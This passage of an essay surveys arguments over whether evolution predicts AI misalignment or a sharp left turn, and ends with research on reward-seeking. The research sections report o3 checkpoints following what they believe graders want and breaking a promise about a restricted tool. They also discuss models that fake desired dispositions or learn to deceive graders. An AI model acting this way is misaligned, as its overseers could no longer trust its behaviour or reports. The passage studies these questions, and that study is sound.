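Ngo tried to turn the dispute into a prediction by claiming that AIs would do scientific research better than a "village idiot" before anyone built AGI. Such a person has the general intelligence that Yudkowsky thought chimpanzees lack, and has much the same kind of brain as Einstein. It would be a surprising coincidence if the limits of narrow AI fell exactly between their abilities. Ngo offered to replace "village idiot" with a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence to avoid the phrase's connotations.

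Yudkowsky found it hard to imagine something with a chimpanzee's general intelligence becoming a superhuman scientist through specialisation. He suspected that a system trained without much general intelligence would stop improving before it reached even the village idiot's level. Ngo called this a strong prediction. He thought specialisation could go further, since something with evolved instincts for football would easily beat von Neumann at it.

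They also disagreed about how close humans are to being unable to do science. Yudkowsky said that if everyone lost 30 IQ points, science might not get much beyond where it is now. Ngo thought it would be an odd coincidence if humans were only just capable of science. Yudkowsky replied that we should expect a species that has only just begun to do science to find it barely possible. Ngo said this describes civilisation better than science, because people could improve spears and ploughs by tinkering but could never have reached relativity that way.

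Ngo suggested comparing GPT-3 with a person at the 10th percentile by giving the person an economics textbook for a month and then asking both about inflation and prices. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had learned from a different kind of material, that rearranging sentences about economics had little to do with science, and that GPT-3 could not have invented a handaxe. The quiz soon stopped being a useful comparison, as OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored in the top fifth on a standard American exam in introductory macroeconomics.

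Yudkowsky was also "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not start producing sound and correct science papers, and he was right. He thought the same was largely true of a GPT-5 that was only a bigger GPT-3. He could not rule out that people might find some way to get a system to write such papers within five years, but he suspected that the system would have picked up deep patterns along the way.

Those five years ended in October 2026, the month OpenAI released its 700 mathematical results. Ngo had predicted that AI could do mathematics "shallowly", as it plays Go. In mathematics, at least, AI now does research far beyond what a below-average person could do, as Ngo expected. But general language models did this research, so Yudkowsky's doubts about a specialised chimpanzee remain untested. The proofs also don't show that these models can found a new experimental science, which he thought nanotechnology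 would require.

### Pope's case against the analogy

Soares later used the term "sharp left turn" for a stage at which an AI's abilities suddenly generalise widely while its alignment does not. People cited human history as one reason to expect this. In 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued that human history gives no reason to expect it, because the human take-off had a cause that AI development does not share.

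In most species, he wrote, animals learn throughout their lives and then die, taking nearly everything they have learned with them. Only the slight shift in the gene pool remains. Culture let humans keep some of the learning. Pope estimated how much this was worth by supposing that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 per second × 20 years × 31.6 million seconds per year ≈ 1.26 billion updates

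Natural selection takes one step over the same period. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture, the equivalent of about 126,000 updates is kept. Pope rounded this down and concluded that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

Pope counts one update in a brain as worth at least as much as one generation of selection across a whole population. He thought this conservative, but nobody has measured it. But even if culture preserved a thousand times less of what people learn than he assumed, it would still be over 100 times faster than evolution.

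On this account, the jump happened because almost everything animals learned had been lost instead of passed on. Once culture preserved some of it, progress could speed up enormously without any sudden change in individual brains. Such a jump could happen only once, because going from keeping almost nothing to keeping something is a much bigger change than keeping slightly more. AI developers have no comparable loss to fix, because a network keeps what it learns in training.

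AI developers usually train each new model from scratch, but each model uses much more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones combined would have used only about 11% as much as the newest. Recovering all that work would help a little, but it would not make progress 100,000 times faster.

Pope thought AIs might cause a fast take-off by doing AI research or by seeking out their own training data. But he expected a smaller jump than culture had produced, and one that researchers could study as it developed.

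### Replies to Pope

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called it "quite a leap" to discard evolution entirely because one can explain a single development in it. He argued that anyone would be less worried about AI if civilisation had taken millions of years of slow, steady gains and people consciously worked to spread their genes, so what actually happened must count as evidence.

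Pope replied that the strength of this evidence depends on whether the jump in human ability would have happened anyway. The jump supports the idea that minds in general tend to make such jumps only if it was more likely with that tendency than without it. If it was almost certain either way, because culture began to preserve learning that had previously been lost, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the jump is almost no evidence for the tendency.

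His logic is sound, but it requires near certainty that his explanation is right. Suppose someone thinks his explanation is 70% likely to be right and that, if it is wrong, the jump had only a 10% chance of happening without a general tendency. The jump then had a 73% chance of happening without the tendency (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1), compared with nearly 100% with it. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so human history is still weak evidence for a general tendency.

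Other critics of Pope cast doubt on this explanation by pointing out that animals already have ways of passing things on besides genes, including teaching, imitation and changes to their surroundings such as beaver dams. Monkeys have "mirror" neurons, which fire both when the animal acts and when it sees another do the same thing, and which might allow a good deal of imitation. If passing on more was so valuable, it is puzzling that these abilities did not develop further much sooner. Perhaps animals could already pass on enough but had little worth passing on. Culture may be a second evolutionary search, in which ideas compete and spread, and it may have started when our ancestors stumbled on the right first ideas. A similar accident among AIs could happen suddenly. A defender of Pope can answer that imitation copies what an animal does without explaining why it works, so each generation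 has little to build on. Nobody knows enough about early culture to settle this.

Mowshowitz also argued that AIs improving AI would closely resemble humans teaching humans. If many copies of these AIs did the work of human researchers at machine speed, he expected vast superintelligence within years, which seemed to him "a sharp enough left turn". Pope replied that fast progress counts as a sharp left turn only if alignment also fails.

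In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues that intelligence has a simple core. He points out that the human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times, that the design of the whole brain has to fit in a small genome, and that not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design, and a person can learn industrial design or how to operate a new kind of robot without anyone redesigning their brain. Byrnes expects someone to find a comparable algorithm for AI, and thinks it might then take 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence.

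The cortex shows that a compact design can learn an enormous range of things, but it is weaker evidence for a sudden jump. Chimpanzees have a cortex built on the same general plan, so the plan alone cannot explain why only humans built rockets. Byrnes also predicts that large language models will never manage projects such as founding and running a large company on their own. The proofs of 2026 do not refute that, but they make such a low limit on the models' abilities harder to defend. Byrnes had given the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might remain unsolved despite heavy investment.

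### Has AI progress been gradual or sudden?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, and that our ancestors improved at these quickly once they began to matter for fitness. AI developers select for useful abilities all along, so he saw less reason to expect a similar leap in AI. When he and Yudkowsky discussed the implications for AI in November 2021, Christiano expected few giant jumps in fields where many people are already making steady progress, and expected money to draw many people into any field that matters. Yudkowsky thought the decisive advance could come from a line of research that few had bothered to pursue.

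Measurements have mostly fit Christiano's view. In March 2025 the research group METR reported that the length of software tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. METR measured a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. This growth is very fast, but no single model accounts for most of it.

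Progress in mathematics looks more sudden. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems in 2024, and the best AI systems solved five in 2025. Sixteen months later a model had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The two records are compatible, because an ability that grows steadily can still go from just below the level a famous problem requires to just above it within a month. A sharp left turn would look like a jump across many fields at once that also broke safeguards that had worked until then.

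## What natural selection shows about the goals that training produces

Yudkowsky's argument about goals came up in the last half hour of the first session, on 5 September 2021. Ngo had predicted earlier that evening that developers would produce a very large amount of data rewarding AIs for following human instructions. He now suggested that a mind could have obedience as its rough goal as easily as maximising paperclips. He thought such training would, by default, make obedience about as strong as the human survival instinct. People often act against that instinct, but he considered obedience of that strength a pretty good starting point.

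Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant something as strong as the human instinct to explicitly maximise inclusive genetic fitness. His point was that humans have no such instinct. Ngo answered that our ancestors could not understand the concept of fitness and did not know how to achieve it, so it makes sense that selection never pointed them directly at it. Yudkowsky replied that optimising hard for a thing still yields its correlates. He made an exception for wherever gradient descent works very differently from a search over genes, "which, admittedly, it does".

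Ngo then named the correlate he had seen people discuss most, in which an AI does whatever would make a human rate it highly instead of what the human wants. He asked whether Yudkowsky feared this one in particular or correlates in general. Yudkowsky did not answer directly that evening. He discussed why it would be easier to train an AI to pursue paperclips than to obey, which led to his remarks on books of regulations before they ran out of time. He proposed resuming there, but on 8 September Ngo suggested starting with something else.

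That left open which correlates to expect, and whether it matters that an AI, unlike an early hominid, can understand what its trainers want.

### The argument and the taste for sugar

The argument from fitness has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness as such.
3. Training an AI resembles natural selection in whatever respect produced this result.
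4. A trained AI will therefore not, by default, pursue its training objective as such.

An AI of this kind would be a case of inner misalignment. The human taste for sugar shows how this can happen. For most of human history, sweet food meant ripe fruit and honey, and calories were often scarce. People with a gene variant that made sweetness more pleasant ate more of these foods, survived lean seasons slightly more often and left slightly more children, so the variant spread. Someone who wanted calories, or who wanted descendants and knew how food leads to them, would have picked the same fruit, and selection acted on what people ate, whatever their motive.

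A liking for sweetness was also much easier to evolve. Yudkowsky made the same point about rotten food in a 2022 conversation with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. A mutation can more easily produce an animal that dislikes eating rotten food than one that wants to maximise its fitness and is born knowing how rotten food affects its fitness.

Now that sugar is cheap, the same liking contributes to obesity and tooth decay. People also buy drinks sweetened with sucralose, which is about 600 times as sweet as sugar and supplies almost no calories. People who choose these drinks want the sweetness and are deliberately avoiding the calories that once made the liking for it useful.

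This one case proves that an optimiser can produce a mind whose goals differ from the optimiser's measure of success. It doesn't show how often that happens, so the claim that it happens "by default" depends on the third premise.

### Whether fitness was the target

Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) challenges the first two premises. Sotala imagines breeding moths for a light colour. At the start, 60% of the gene copies in the population are the light variant. The breeder's choices mean that each light copy leaves 45 copies in the next generation and each dark copy leaves 32.5, for an average of 40. An equation that George Price published in 1970 gives the change in the light variant's share, *p*:

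Δ*p* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *w* is the number of copies a gene leaves, *w̄* is its average, and *z* is 1 for a light copy and 0 for a dark one. The covariance is 0.6 × 45 − 0.6 × 40 = 3, so the share of light copies rises by 3/40, from 60% to 67.5%. The breeder was selecting for light moths, and fitness measures only how strong that selection was.

The traits that natural selection favours keep changing. Dark peppered moths spread in England when soot blackened the cities, and light ones returned when the air cleared. Some bacteria evolve a toxin together with its antidote, lose both once all their rivals are immune, and then evolve them again. AI developers can keep selecting for the same thing, so Sotala expects an AI to be more likely than a human to keep doing what its makers selected it for.

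Sotala also thinks people still want most of what selection favoured, including sex, having children and protecting them. People had long limited their families by infanticide and neglect, so contraception did not suddenly break the link between sex and family size. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom they are an asset.

Defenders of the analogy reply that birds and soot, unlike a breeder, cannot choose a colour at random. Dark moths spread because they survived, so survival is closer to the target than darkness is. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward an AI for the results of its actions, also has shifting targets. A Go program that trains against copies of itself may win with a trick until its opponents learn to counter it. Sotala answers that the program is always trying to win, whereas selection favours opposite traits in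 the bacteria at different times. But one could equally describe the bacteria as always competing to reproduce, so this contrast depends partly on how one describes the two cases. Price's equation also supports the defenders, since any trait that covaries with success will spread, including traits nobody had in mind.

Separating two claims removes much of the disagreement. The modest claim, which Sotala accepts, is that a drive keeps operating after its consequences have changed. The strong claim is that human history gives reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart unrecognisably from its training. The taste for sugar supports only the modest claim. More abstract drives do allow larger changes. Fear of disease, for example, eventually led people to eradicate smallpox, which no forager could have attempted, though a forager would probably have understood and welcomed it.

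*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and counts humans as a success by evolution's measure, because intelligence enormously increased their numbers. The current population of more than eight billion supports this view. But more than half of all countries, including most of the richest, have birth rates too low to replace their populations, so the success may be temporary. It therefore offers only limited reassurance to a developer who needs an AI to keep its goals as it becomes more powerful.

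### Genes, parameters and concepts

Yudkowsky gave Alexander an estimate of how little information about the brain's wiring natural selection can encode in the genome. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, each holding two bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. If 90% of this is junk and a tenth of the rest describes how to wire the brain, 7.5 megabytes remain for about 100 trillion synapses, or one bit for every 1.7 million synapses. Gradient descent, by contrast, can adjust every parameter of a network directly.

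The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that most human values are inaccessible to the genome, because each brain forms its own concepts during life and stores them in places the genes don't fix in advance. Genes can wire up crude signals such as sweetness and pain, but they can't attach a desire to the learned concept of a descendant.

Quintin Pope applies this reasoning to ice cream in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He replies that evolution gave people reward circuits that respond to sugar and fat. When a modern child eats ice cream, these circuits fire and the child learns to like it. On this view, the child has learned exactly what its reward system rewarded. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding bad behaviour.

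Pope is right about how the taste develops, but developers can follow his lesson only if they recognise bad behaviour whenever they reward it. Even complete control over the parameters is of limited help, because two networks that behave identically in training receive identical scores. If one has the goal of being honest and the other has the goal of appearing honest, the scores won't lead gradient descent to favour the first.

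Yudkowsky and Soares restated the analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using sucralose as one example. They argue that the link between what training rewards and what the resulting mind wants is too complicated to predict, and that an AI's preferences would therefore probably be strange and incompatible with human survival.

The strongest objection to this comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He points out that natural selection could not have aimed humans directly at genetic fitness, but today's AIs learn very early what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty", which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. Ngo had made the point about natural selection in 2021. Carlsmith grants that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it, so his argument supports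 only a higher chance of success, not a guarantee.

### Breeding and upbringing

In 2022 Paul Christiano proposed animal breeding as a better comparison than natural selection, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thought that if humans had been bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, they would quite likely show those traits across the range of present human behaviour. He expected the method to fail eventually, but with careful breeders perhaps only once abilities were far beyond human level. Carlsmith has similarly pointed out that nothing in evolution was aimed at avoiding misalignment.

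Selection for a disposition can instil it quickly, as a long experiment on foxes shows. Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia in 1959, choosing the tamest in each generation. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported that 18% of the pups sought human contact much as dogs do by the tenth generation, and 35% by the twentieth. But a capable AI might work out which disposition its trainers are looking for and pretend to have it until it has been selected, which foxes can't do.

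Alexander raised the same worry about children. When parents punish a child for stealing, the child might learn not to steal or only not to get caught. Most people acquire some real aversion to stealing, and Alexander asked why AIs would not. Yudkowsky replied that children have innate machinery for acquiring it. He compared them to animals that grow thicker fur in the cold. Such an animal needs more built-in machinery than one that always has thick fur, and a different species put in the cold won't grow the same coat. Punishing an AI for stealing might likewise fail to produce a conscience because the AI lacks the parts from which humans build one.

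Alexander suggested a simpler explanation. A five-year-old who tries to steal in secret gets caught, because five-year-olds are bad at secrecy. The child settles on "never steal" and doesn't test the rule again. Yudkowsky thought experimental psychology ruled this out, and cited evidence that people solve a logic puzzle more easily when it involves catching cheats. He also cited the Soviet Union's failure to raise a new kind of human, which is weaker evidence because that project could have failed for many other reasons.

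Alexander's mechanism is compatible with innate machinery for detecting cheats, and it could in principle operate in an AI too. But it requires the learner to get caught nearly every time while the habit forms. An AI that is sometimes rewarded for deceiving its grader is learning to deceive instead.

Later in the conversation, Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed an AI trained to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. Yudkowsky allowed that training might produce the intended behaviour in a general AI no smarter than a human, if developers could train it safely in an environment exactly like the one they would use it in and if the loss function captured everything they wanted. He said that no known task that could save the world meets those conditions. His argument therefore depends on a change of circumstances, like the shift from scarce to plentiful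 sugar, and gives little reason to expect trouble without one.

### Reward-seeking in trained models

Ngo later described the problem in terms of how developers train neural networks. In a 2022 paper with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, he gave three reasons why a network might learn the wrong goals. Developers may consistently reward the wrong thing, the network may learn to pursue the feedback itself, or it may learn to pursue something that only happens to accompany reward. The second reason is a broader form of the correlate he had named to Yudkowsky.

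An AI's ability to understand concepts also complicates the comparison with evolution. Hominids could not pursue genetic fitness as such because they had no concept of it, but an AI that can understand honesty can also understand what earns a high score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who takes reward-seeking AIs seriously should also consider AIs that pursue other versions of what training selects for. Such an AI would pursue something very close to its training objective, contrary to the fourth step of the argument, and could still be dangerous.

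Turner warned in 2022 against assuming that reinforcement learning makes reward a model's goal. Reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action, and that computation may not have represented reward at all. So researchers have to test for reward-seeking. This is difficult because, whenever the grader rewards the behaviour that developers intend, a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same way as one that aims to do what the developers intend.

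Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks that gave the copies opposite beliefs. One copy learned that its grader prefers a feature *f*, such as a compact way of writing loops in code, while users or developers prefer the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. In a companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they define the result as:

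grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* − rate of *f* when the grader prefers the alternative

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that ignores both parties has a gap of zero. The researchers applied the test to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions tended to follow the grader more. Their preferences between other parties changed comparatively little.

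They also tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

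The late version looks far more honest than the earlier one if it believes honesty earns reward, and far less honest if it believes the opposite. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tested a different model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

The o3 result is the best evidence so far that training can produce the correlate Ngo described, though with an automated grader instead of a human rater. It supports Yudkowsky's claim that hard optimisation yields correlates. It is weaker evidence for the book's picture of strange and unpredictable desires, because Ngo had described this correlate five years earlier.

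The study's evidence is limited because the trend appeared only on some tasks and the released o3 also had safety training. In the earlier version, both sets of documents made promise-breaking rarer than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

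Researchers are also trying to explain why reinforcement learning makes some traits more common. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for measuring these pressures, much as Price's equation does for genes. Højmark and colleagues suggest why reward-seeking might spread: following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments, so they expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely on it more. They also doubt that training in more varied situations, the standard remedy for a narrow correlate, would be enough to remove reward-seeking. Adding situations in which sweetness doesn't predict calories would weaken a taste for sweetness, but a model that works out each grader's preferences can score well in every situation.

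Other experiments have had more success in instilling intended values. In 2026 OpenAI reported that a model did better on several alignment tests after reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B. After 100 training steps, with about 51,000 attempts at prompts in all, the model improved in areas it had not trained on and behaved better when prompts pushed it to adopt a harmful persona.

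Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve. Even so, the results with GPT-OSS-20B count against any claim that training yields only narrow correlates of what it rewards, since the traits carried over to unfamiliar situations. The results don't show why the model behaves well, because a model that had learned to please graders could also do well on such tests. Giving two copies of the trained model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, would help show whether it is trying to please graders.
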